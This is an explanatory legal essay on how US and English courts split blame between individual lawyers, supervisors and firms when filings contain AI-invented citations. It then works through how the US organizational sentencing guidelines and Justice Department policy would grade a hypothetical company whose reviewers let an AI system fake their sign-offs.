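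According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, US federal courts dealt with 367 cases of invented citations in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would exceed 880. The figures exclude state courts and false citations that nobody noticed. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem "shows no sign of abating". It is easier to separate a person's mistake from an organization's fault in these cases than in car crashes, because the judge often establishes who drafted, edited and signed each document.

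### Five citations that nobody opened

One of the most detailed accounts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), which Judge Anna Manasco issued on July 23 in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, and the law firm Butler Snow was defending Dunn at public expense. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side obtains evidence from the other. The first motion, which asked for permission to question Johnson under oath, contained four false citations. The second, which asked the court to make him answer written questions and produce documents, contained one.

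William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two of the arguments and inserted the results without looking any of them up. Cranford proofread these additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. Lunsford, who led the practice group, was named under both motions. He never read the first, and he scanned the second and approved it by email within about fifteen minutes.

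Two more lawyers' names were on the motions. Daniel Chism had received copies of the drafts but had not worked on them, and Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name by mistake. Potter had published an article warning lawyers about the misuse of AI. Manasco released both because nothing in the record contradicted their accounts.

She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and other licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She considered a fine too weak because other judges' fines had plainly not stopped the practice.

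Manasco judged each of the three lawyers on what he had personally failed to do. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and from his own firm, which she called "recklessness in the extreme". Cranford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, but he had signed the motions, and even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Lunsford did not know either, but he had let his name go on both documents without verifying anything or asking anyone else to. Manasco accepted that typing errors slip into citations despite lawyers' best efforts. A wrong page number can therefore be a one-off error, but five false citations in two short motions hardly can, since almost any check would have caught them.

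### The evidence that spared the firm

Butler Snow had acted early, in June 2023, when its general counsel emailed all its lawyers that output from AI language models could look perfectly researched and still be wholly inaccurate. The email set a policy requiring lawyers to get written permission from the head of their practice group before using such a tool for research, and to check the results by traditional methods. When the firm gave its lawyers CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal database Westlaw, in January 2025, it issued a second policy requiring them to verify all output. It also had a committee drafting a more comprehensive policy.

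After Manasco demanded an explanation, the firm reminded its lawyers of their duties, promised more training and said it would require a check of every citation before filing. It reviewed 40 earlier cases involving the five lawyers, then paid another large firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other invented cases and no real cases cited for unrelated points.

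Manasco held that she should judge the firm on its own conduct, and that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Butler Snow had asked for no more than a modest sanction, and she imposed none on the firm. The outside review also helped the three lawyers by persuading her that she did not need to suspend them.

Her findings about Lunsford make the firm's release harder to defend. He said at the hearing that when he or Reeves saw a gap in a draft, they usually filled it with citations from the group's earlier briefs, a practice that had developed over almost fifteen years. He also said the group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it. Manasco concluded that the team reused this material "apparently without verification" and that Lunsford did not require his lawyers to do or verify legal research for each case. She added that he would have done nothing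 differently in Cranford's place and had not expected Cranford to act differently.

That last finding comes close to the substitution test. Another lawyer working under Lunsford would probably have filed the same motions, which is a reason to look at how the group worked. The firm's AI policy also depended on Lunsford. It required group leaders to approve the use of ChatGPT, but the firm's lawyer confirmed that the leaders themselves needed nobody's permission to use it. Butler Snow's general counsel conceded that the firm had no policy on whose names could go on a filing. He also said the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it. The lack of that check had let the false citations reach the court.

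The review of 2,400 citations is strong evidence of how often invented cases had got through, but much weaker evidence that anyone had been checking. A team that copies real citations from old briefs will file almost no invented ones, whether or not it rereads them, until someone adds citations from a source that makes them up. The old citations were at least relevant, which counts in the group's favour. The review also covered only federal courts in Alabama and the appeals court above them, although Lunsford had a hearing in Georgia that same week.

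Still, nothing in the order suggests that the firm's management knew how Lunsford's group worked. Manasco was deciding whether Butler Snow had acted in bad faith, or so recklessly that it amounted to bad faith, and a firm that warned its lawyers two years in advance is unlikely to have done either. She was not deciding whether the firm had been negligent, which would have been a much closer question.

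### How the choice of rule decides who is to blame

Manasco applied the bad-faith standard only because the usual rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, did not cover the motions. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The standard is objective, so an honest lawyer who checks nothing still breaks the rule. Rule 11(c)(1) extends responsibility to the employer: "Absent exceptional circumstances, a law firm must be held jointly responsible" for a violation by its partner, associate or employee.

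This presumption reversed *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court held that a judge could sanction only the individual who signed, not the firm. The Court reasoned that the rule was meant to impress on signers a personal duty they could not delegate. A 1993 amendment extended the sanctions to firms. Amendments that year also removed discovery motions from Rule 11, on the theory that the discovery rules had their own sanctions. Manasco found that those sanctions did not cover false statements of law, and called this an apparently unintended anomaly. Alabama's ethics rule on honesty to courts did not clearly apply either, since it forbids only "knowing" falsehoods. The false citations had reached the court because none of the three lawyers had checked them.

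That left the court's inherent power, which is judges' authority to control their own proceedings without a specific rule. In the federal appeals circuit that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ordinary recklessness is not enough for a judge to use this power. The judge must find bad faith or its equivalent separately for each person or firm.

If Reeves had put the same citations into a motion to dismiss, Rule 11 would have applied. Manasco wrote that Cranford's conduct would then have been "a textbook Rule 11 violation". Butler Snow would have been presumed jointly responsible unless there were exceptional circumstances. The firm argued as though Rule 11 did apply, and acknowledged this presumption. But when a judge in that circuit raises the matter without a request from the other side, the violation has to be "akin to contempt". Manasco did not think this required proof of bad faith,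 but the appeals court has not settled the point.

A third set of rules concerns supervision. Most states have adopted the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, with changes. Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. Direct supervisors must make similar efforts for the lawyers they supervise. A supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's violation only if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 imposes parallel duties for supervising nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

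| Rule | Whose conduct matters | What the judge or regulator must find | Effect of a good firm policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11(c)(1) | The lawyer's, with the firm presumed jointly responsible | No reasonable inquiry before filing | Little, unless it amounts to exceptional circumstances |
| Inherent power | Each lawyer's and the firm's, taken separately | Bad faith or its equivalent | Large, because it is evidence of the firm's good faith |
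| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | The manager's or supervisor's | No reasonable efforts to make others comply | Helpful, but a manager may also have to show that someone enforced it |

Rule 11(c)(1) resembles vicarious liability. Rule 5.1 resembles direct negligence, except that it usually holds an individual manager responsible, not the firm. New York's versions also place duties on the firm. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York trial-court decision, *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, which explained the duties of supervisors and firms but concluded that the lapses did not warrant a disciplinary investigation. Manasco's criticism of how Lunsford ran his team would fit under Rule 5.1, although she did not rely on it.

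### Gordon Rees and the meaning of "exceptional circumstances"

Four months after *Johnson*, Christopher Hawkins, a bankruptcy judge in the same state, had to decide a similar case in which the presumption did apply. The firm, Gordon Rees, has more than 1,600 lawyers in over 80 offices, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). Cassie Preston, a lawyer in its Atlanta office, represented a company to which a bankrupt hospital owed money. Hawkins had already challenged her in July 2025 about authorities that did not support her arguments. She then filed a motion containing invented cases and quotations. When her opponents pointed them out, she filed two more documents, one of which attributed an invented quotation from the motion to a different case. At a hearing in August, Hawkins asked whether anyone had used AI to prepare the motion,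 and Preston said no, which she later admitted was false.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) reprimanded her and ended her permission to appear in that court. Her firm, Gordon Rees (2025), had conceded in its written response that the bankruptcy version of Rule 11 made it responsible for her, and had noted that Rule 11 did not apply in *Johnson*. Judge Hawkins quoted the presumption that a firm is jointly responsible absent exceptional circumstances. He identified no such circumstances, but he imposed no sanction on the firm because it had taken "reasonable steps" both before and after he demanded an explanation.

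Those steps were much like Butler Snow's. Gordon Rees had adopted an AI policy in June 2023 and updated it in July 2025. In September 2025 it began requiring lawyers to check every citation before filing a document, and it then trained its partners on the risks. A partner reviewed some 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, cite-checked the court filings among them, and found one other filing with an apparent hallucination, in a Georgia state court. The firm also repaid all $55,721.20 of its opponents' legal fees, with $35,227.20 going to a lender and $20,494.00 to the hospital and a related company.

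The firm's steps may well have been reasonable, but they were hardly exceptional. Two large firms in two Alabama cases had each adopted an AI policy in the same month of 2023. If an ordinary policy is enough to rebut the presumption, a firm is liable only when it has been careless, and a rule written like vicarious liability becomes a rule about the firm's own negligence. Hawkins's result is easier to defend on the ground that a Rule 11 sanction must not exceed what is needed to deter repetition, and the firm had already paid everything its opponents had asked for. He could have held the firm jointly responsible and then decided that nothing more was necessary.

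The opinion also contains evidence of weak supervision. The firm had a bankruptcy group, but Preston, who had little experience in the field, never consulted it, and no formal policy required her to. Hawkins first questioned her authorities in open court seven weeks before he issued his order on August 28, but management learned of the trouble only after the order. Afterwards the firm assigned a partner to every case she had been handling alone. The one gap Hawkins identified in the firm's measures was that it had no specific record that she had ever acknowledged its AI policy. The ABA Journal reports that he ordered Gordon Rees to give its lawyers his opinion and the updated policies, and to verify that they had received them.

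The Learned Hand formula gives a rough test of whether either firm was careless not to require a check of every citation earlier. The 330 filings that Morgan Lewis reviewed contained about seven citations each. If a check takes five minutes per citation and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, checking one filing costs about $180. If one filing in 330 leads to a loss of $55,721, the amount Gordon Rees repaid, the expected loss is about $169 per filing. The two sums are nearly equal, and the second leaves out the cost of an outside review or of losing the right to represent the client. The rate of one in 330 is probably too high for law firms in general, because Butler Snow's record came under review only after something had gone wrong. But at Butler Snow it would have been enough for Cranford to look up the five citations that Reeves added, which would have taken 25 minutes.

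Excusing firms that have policies encourages firms to write them, and US sentencing law offers convicted organizations similar credit for a compliance program. But a policy is easy to write and may not change what employees do. Both firms had a 2023 policy, and a lawyer at each one broke it.

### Firms that had to pay

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a federal case in California, had nearly the opposite outcome to *Johnson*. According to a survey of earlier sanctions by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the plaintiff's law firms had to pay the defendants $31,100. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed by the court to handle the dispute,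 found that the lawyers' collective conduct was tantamount to bad faith, but he accepted their apologies and declined to punish any of them individually.

*Lacey* was also a discovery dispute, and Wilner, like Manasco, made a finding equivalent to bad faith, so the choice of rule does not fully explain the different outcomes. The facts offer a partial explanation. Reeves broke a firm rule he knew about, whereas the failure in *Lacey* lay largely in a handover between two firms, a typical case of the problem of many hands. But Cranford had also received false citations from a colleague without knowing their source, and Manasco disqualified him, which makes the two decisions difficult to reconcile on that point.

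More recent rulings have penalized firms alongside their lawyers. UIC Law Library describes *Jordan* and *Rivera*. *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (Mealey's, 2026) covers the New York trial-court ruling, and *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (Mealey's, 2026) covers the split in *Landberg*.

| Ruling | Lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, Illinois, December 2025 | $10,000 | $49,500 |
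| New York trial court, early 2026 | $1,000 each for two lawyers | $8,000 |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, Alabama, March 2026 | Reprimand, disqualification, three-month suspension; more than $47,000 together with the firm | Reprimand and disqualification; more than $47,000 together with the lawyer |
| *Landberg v. City of New York*, New York, June 2026 | $8,000 | $2,500 |

In the three rulings that set separate sums for the firm and its lawyers, the firm's share of the total ranges from 24 per cent in *Landberg* to 83 per cent in *Jordan*. The payments serve different purposes. In the New York trial court, the two lawyers' $1,000 sanctions were penalties, while the firm's $8,000 reimbursed the other side. In *Landberg*, an appeal over a fall on a loose brick, the brief relied on three cases that did not exist (Flanagan, 2026, *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty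 Reliance*). The lawyer admitted that he had not verified his AI-generated research (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*).

*Rivera* is the best comparison with *Johnson*, because Manasco decided both. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Order* (2026), Joshua Watkins, a partner in the firm Burrill Watkins, filed a response to a motion to dismiss that contained false citations. Less than five hours later, at 4:28 a.m., he emailed the court a "correct" version, which still contained false citations. He blamed a computer error and a filing mishap. Manasco also considered a state-court case in which another judge had found an invented case in one of Watkins's filings, because it was relevant to whether this was a "one-off accident" or a pattern.

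Whether a pattern in one lawyer's work reflects on his firm depends partly on whether the firm had notice of it, and here the two sides disagreed. Joshua Burrill, the other name partner, said that he did not regularly review drafts, that Watkins had concealed the proceedings, and that the firm learned the full story only on July 10, 2025, more than three weeks after the first hearing. Watkins replied that the office administrator had been receiving the court's electronic notices all along and saving the documents to a shared drive, and that Burrill had been directing the case. He also claimed that he was the only lawyer actively handling the firm's federal cases, that he was recovering from pneumonia, and that the firm expected its lawyers to start by 5 a.m., six days a week. If Watkins was right about the notices, the firm had received the information and nobody had acted on it.

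Burrill Watkins said that it, too, had required lawyers to verify AI output, and it removed Watkins within days of when it said it had learned the full story. But it was in a weaker position than Butler Snow in two respects. It filed no response of its own by the court's first deadline. The false citations were also in a response to a motion to dismiss, so the exception for discovery motions did not protect the firm from Rule 11's presumption.

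### Holding managers responsible

Some judges have looked for fault in a firm's managers, rather than only in the lawyer who made the mistake or the firm as a whole. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* reports that in 2026 Judge Kang fined Webb, the managing partner of a California firm, $1,001 over a junior lawyer's false citation and ordered him to train in supervision and the ethical use of AI. Kang reasoned that managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their lawyers are truthful with courts. Webb's responsibility is close to what Thompson calls design responsibility, because he had the authority to change how the firm worked.

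Other judges have sanctioned individual lawyers but also required them to address their firms' procedures. In a Kansas patent case in February 2026, Judge Julie Robinson sanctioned four lawyers under Rule 11, though only one had used ChatGPT. She fined that lawyer $5,000, two others $3,000 each and the local lawyer $1,000, because all four had failed to check the document, according to ip fray, a news site on patent disputes. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that she also required one of the lawyers fined $3,000 to file a description of his firm's procedures for preventing a repeat. In Maine, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

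Judges differ on how much to expect of a lawyer who signs late in the process. A Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The Kansas local lawyer, by contrast, had to pay. A last-minute signature often reflects how the whole team organized its work, so fining only the signer may miss the people who set the timetable.

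The High Court of England and Wales gave managers the most explicit warning in *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it decided together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist. The court referred lawyers to their regulators. Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, also called on leaders of legal organizations to take practical measures, including managing partners and heads of chambers (groups of self-employed barristers who share offices and staff). She warned that in future hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities.

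At Butler Snow, that inquiry would have begun with Lunsford, who led the group and did not require his team to verify its research. It would then have moved to the people above him, who had made group leaders the gatekeepers for ChatGPT and would have had to explain how they knew those leaders were enforcing the policy.

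## The US sentencing guidelines for organizations, applied to an AI deployer

Since 1991, Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines has given federal judges a fixed method for setting a convicted organization's fine. The judges who dealt with invented citations had no such method for deciding how much credit a law firm's AI policy deserved. Under Chapter Eight, judges calculate a culpability score based on how the organization behaved before, during and after the crime, and use it to raise or lower the fine. The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, wrote the chapter and in 2004 expanded its standards for compliance programs, meaning an organization's rules, training, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline for preventing and detecting violations. Under the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*, judges still calculate the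 fine range but may impose a fine outside it.

Chapter Eight covers only crimes, and most AI failures are civil matters. The cases against Air Canada, Butler Snow and Tesla were all civil, and a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. AI can also make it harder to show that anyone committed a crime. An organization is generally criminally liable only for offences by its agents, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) counts only individuals as agents. Most federal crimes also require knowledge or intent, so if an AI system sends a false statement to a government agency and no employee knew about it, there may be no crime to sentence. The chapter is still useful outside criminal cases because it shows in unusual detail how officials grade an organization's fault.

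### From the base fine to the fine range

In an invented example, a company with 6,000 employees uses an AI system to screen applications for a federal benefit. The government pays the company to have a person review every decision. To meet the company's billing targets, some reviewers let the AI system write their notes and sign-offs. The company bills for reviews that nobody did and makes an extra $10 million, and the government loses the same amount. Because the reviewers committed this fraud in the course of their work and partly for the company's benefit, the company is criminally liable too.

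The judge starts with a base fine, which measures how serious the offence was. It is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the organization's gain, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the table's figures for inflation, for offences committed on or after November 1, 2026. Under the new figures, a wire fraud with a $10 million loss would start at about level 25, for which the table gives $7 million. The company's gain of $10 million is larger, so it becomes the base fine.

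Next comes the culpability score. Every organization starts with 5 points, and the judge adds or subtracts the following.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Senior staff were involved, or managers widely tolerated the offence, in an organization or unit with at least 5,000 / 1,000 / 200 employees | +5 / +4 / +3 |
| One person with substantial authority was involved, in an organization with at least 50 / 10 employees | +2 / +1 |
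| A criminal finding of similar misconduct, or two civil or administrative ones, less than 5 / 10 years before the offence | +2 / +1 |
| The offence violated a court order, or repeated the misconduct that led to probation / violated probation in another way | +2 / +1 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| An effective compliance program at the time of the offence | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
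| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility only | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

Only the largest applicable figure counts for involvement, for past misconduct, for violated orders, and for reporting and cooperation.

A manager can be "involved" in an offence without taking part, either by knowing of it and taking no reasonable steps to stop it, or by being wilfully ignorant of it. Wilful ignorance means failing to investigate despite knowing facts that would lead a reasonable person to do so. If the head of the benefits division saw that reviewers were signing off 200 files an hour and did not ask how, that could add 5 points to the organization's culpability score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission justifies the higher points for larger organizations partly by arguing that professional managers who tolerate crime are abusing a position of trust.

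The score determines two multipliers, and the judge applies them to the base fine to find the bottom and top of the range.

| Culpability score | Minimum multiplier | Maximum multiplier | Range on a $10 million base fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 | $20–40 million |
| 9 | 1.80 | 3.60 | $18–36 million |
| 8 | 1.60 | 3.20 | $16–32 million |
| 7 | 1.40 | 2.80 | $14–28 million |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.40 | $12–24 million |
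| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | $10–20 million |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | $8–16 million |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.20 | $6–12 million |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | $4–8 million |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | $2–4 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 | 0.20 | $0.5–2 million |

### What counts as an effective program

To earn the 3 points for a compliance program, an organization must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promote a culture of obeying the law. Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines sets seven minimum requirements:

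1. The organization has standards and internal controls that can reduce the likelihood of crime.
2. Its board understands and oversees the program, a senior person has overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it from day to day has enough resources and direct access to the board.
3. It makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal or similar conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
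4. It trains its directors, managers and employees, and its outside agents where appropriate.
5. It monitors and audits its work, evaluates the program periodically, and gives staff a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. It backs the program with incentives and discipline, including discipline for people who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect a crime.
7. After a crime, it responds appropriately and changes the program where necessary.

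The organization must also reassess its risks periodically and adjust the program to them. A small organization can meet the requirements less formally, for example by training people at staff meetings. For the benefits company, the fifth requirement would probably mean comparing sign-offs with records of how long each reviewer had the file open. A written rule against letting the AI system do the review would satisfy little beyond the first requirement.

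Under section 8B2.1, a failure to prevent or detect the offence "does not necessarily mean that the program is not generally effective". Otherwise no organization could earn credit for an effective program, because every organization that is sentenced has failed to prevent at least one offence. The offence may be a one-off error, so the judge has to look at how the company designed, ran and enforced its program, and cannot infer the program's quality from a single crime.

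According to the commentary on the same section, however, "recurrence of similar misconduct creates doubt" about whether the organization took reasonable steps to meet the requirements. Misconduct can be similar even if it breaks a different law. If the benefits company had previously used AI to forge inspection records, a judge could count that as similar even though the records and customer were different. But the definition of similar misconduct refers to earlier conduct, so thousands of false sign-offs by the same reviewers, all made before anyone noticed, probably count as one episode. If the false sign-offs continued after an audit exposed them, that would be much more damaging.

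The company can still try to dispel the doubt, for instance by showing that it fixed the earlier weakness and that the new offence arose in another way. If it fails, and a court had convicted it of the earlier misconduct within the previous five years, it loses its 3-point credit and has 2 points added for its history. Its score then rises from 2 to 7, and its fine range from $4–8 million to $14–28 million, before any credit for cooperation.

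The sentence about recurrence is in the Commission's commentary, not in the guideline itself, and lawyers dispute how much weight judges must give to commentary. At a Supreme Court hearing on the question, the justices appeared skeptical of the arguments against deferring to commentary, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*.

### Two fines for the same fraud

Suppose first that the benefits company has an effective program. A spot check turns up the false sign-offs, and no manager was involved. The company promptly reports the fraud, cooperates fully and pleads guilty. Its score is 5 − 3 − 5 = −3, so its fine range is $500,000 to $2 million.

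Now suppose the head of the benefits division knew what the reviewers were doing and told supervisors to leave them alone. The company denies everything until a jury convicts it. Its score is 5 + 5 = 10, and its fine range is $20 million to $40 million. The minimum is 40 times as high for the same fraud. Other combinations fall in between.

| What happened at the company | Calculation | Score | Range |
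|---|---|---|---|
| Only reviewers involved; effective program; company reports | 5 − 3 − 5 | −3 | $0.5–2 million |
| Only reviewers involved; no effective program; company reports | 5 − 5 | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Only reviewers involved; effective program; company finds and stops the fraud but stays silent, then cooperates when investigators arrive | 5 − 2 | 3 | $6–12 million |
| One supervisor with substantial authority involved; no program credit; company reports | 5 + 2 − 5 | 2 | $4–8 million |
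| Division head tolerated it; program credit under the exception; company reports | 5 + 5 − 3 − 5 | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Division head tolerated it; no program credit; company reports | 5 + 5 − 5 | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Division head tolerated it; company cooperates only when investigators arrive | 5 + 5 − 2 | 8 | $16–32 million |
| Division head tolerated it; no credit of any kind | 5 + 5 | 10 | $20–40 million |

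Several limits on program credit explain these results. An organization loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence it knows about, although it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It also normally loses the credit if senior staff, or the people responsible for the program, took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. If the person involved had substantial authority but was not senior, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the organization proves otherwise. The same presumption applies when a senior person was involved at an organization with fewer than 200 employees.

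A company can escape both the bar and the presumption if it meets four conditions. The people who run the program must report directly to the board or one of its committees, and none of them can have been involved in the offence. The program must also have detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly. For the benefits company, a compliance officer who could bypass the division head would be worth at least $6 million, the difference between the minimum fines with and without the exception.

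If only reviewers were involved and the company reports them, the program credit does not change the range, because self-reporting alone brings the score to 0. A judge may still choose a lower fine within that range if the score is below zero. The program helps such a company mainly by detecting fraud that the company can then report.

The company must repay the government's $10 million on top of the fine, because judges order restitution separately. They also add to the fine any gain that remains after restitution. In total, the company would pay $10.5–12 million in the most favourable case and $30–50 million in the least favourable. Federal law caps the fine for one count at twice the gain or loss where that exceeds the ordinary limit, so a conviction on a single count would reduce the $20–40 million fine range to exactly $20 million. Convictions on more counts can raise the cap.

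### How often organizations earn the credit

In most cases, judges do not apply the whole formula. The U.S. Sentencing Commission received reports of 110 organizations sentenced in fiscal year 2025, and judges applied the fine guidelines to 36 of them, or 32.7 per cent. One reason is that the fine guidelines do not cover some crimes, including environmental offences, which made up 37.3 per cent of the cases. Judges set fines for those offences under general sentencing law instead.

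One of the 36 organizations received credit for an effective program, and none received credit for reporting itself. Twenty-four received extra points because managers had been involved in the offence or had tolerated it. In its 30-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), the Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had earned credit for an effective program.

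These numbers are a poor measure of how many American companies have good programs. About two-thirds of the organizations sentenced in 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and a business that small may have no program other than its owner's oversight. Companies with strong programs may also be sentenced less often, because they commit fewer crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge them.

### What prosecutors ask about AI

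The Justice Department's decision whether to charge a company therefore matters more than the formula in many cases. The department's Criminal Division updated its guide for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, in September 2024. Prosecutors consider whether the company designed its compliance program well, whether it applies the program earnestly and gives it enough resources and authority, and whether the program works in practice. They examine the program both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so a company can benefit from fixes it made in between. They may also credit a program that concentrates on the company's greatest risks, even if it failed to prevent a violation.

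The 2024 update added questions about AI. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, whether it has controls to check that its AI systems are reliable and used only for their intended purposes, and how it trains employees to use them. They also ask "what baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI". To answer that, the benefits company would have needed to know how long an honest review takes and how often a human reviewer disagrees with the system, and reviewers who never disagreed would then have stood out.

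Nicole Argentieri, then a senior official in the Criminal Division, introduced the update in a speech that appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. Her example of a criminal scheme made possible by new technology was "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", which is what the reviewers produced. She said prosecutors would look for tools to detect such schemes and for evidence that the company had tested whether its technology was working as intended. Although the guidance does not require such tools, a company that never considered the risk would find it hard to argue that it had designed its program well.

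### The 2026 enforcement policy and the people involved

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal prosecutors, except in antitrust cases. According to the Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains and compensate victims. Even when there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors may decide not to charge it.

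A company that cooperates and repairs the problem but doesn't qualify for this treatment usually receives a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years. It also gets 50 to 75 per cent off the bottom of the guideline range. In all other cases, prosecutors have discretion over the outcome.

Under this policy, the benefits company that reported its reviewers' fraud would probably avoid both a conviction and the $500,000 minimum fine, though it would still repay the $10 million. The companies most likely to deserve credit for self-reporting are therefore also the most likely to avoid sentencing. This helps explain why no organization received the credit in 2025, when the Criminal Division already had a similar policy.

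Leniency for the company does not extend to the people involved. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the incentives exist "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". The policy's predecessor from May 2025, the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, sets out the detailed terms most clearly. To get full credit for cooperation, a company had to identify everyone involved in the misconduct or responsible for it, whatever their seniority, and hand over all relevant facts not protected by legal privilege. It also had to analyze the root causes and discipline both those responsible and the supervisors of the area where the crime occurred.

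The 2026 version of the DOJ's corporate enforcement policy is "markedly similar" to the 2025 version, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, and the National Law Review notes that it still requires root-cause analysis and discipline. But it gives recurrence more weight. In the 2025 version, a previous case of similar misconduct was an aggravating circumstance only if it had ended within the last five years. Prosecutors now consider such a case "regardless of when it occurred", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

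The cases in Argentieri's speech show how much a company's handling of individuals can affect its penalty. The chemical company Albemarle froze the bonuses of suspected employees, their direct supervisors and people who saw warning signs but failed to prevent the misconduct. It received a 45 per cent reduction in its fine, plus a further reduction equal to the bonuses it withheld. Trafigura, a commodity trader, received only a 10 per cent reduction, partly because it was slow to discipline some employees. Prosecutors therefore do not treat individual and organizational fault as alternatives, because a company shows that it takes its own fault seriously partly by finding out which people were at fault, including those who supervised the work.

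### Why the law rewards companies for policing themselves

The main economic argument for such rewards comes from Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They argued that strict vicarious liability for employees' crimes gives a company good reasons to prevent crimes, for instance by removing bonuses that tempt people to cheat. It gives much weaker reasons for what they called policing, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, because policing also exposes the company's own crimes to the government.

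Suppose a company that does no monitoring has ten offences a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a $10 million fine if discovered. Its expected fines are 10 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $10 million. Monitoring costs $1 million and cuts the offences to six, but raises the chance of discovery to 30 per cent. Expected fines rise to 6 × 0.3 × $10 million, or $18 million. Including the cost of monitoring, the company is $9 million worse off for having prevented four offences. Monitoring saves it money only if the fine for a company that monitors is below $5 million per discovered offence.

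Keeping complete logs of what an AI system did is a form of policing in this sense. The logs help a deployer catch reviewers who let the system do their work, but they give prosecutors evidence against the deployer. Under strict liability with no reward for policing, a deployer would have a financial reason to delete the logs early.

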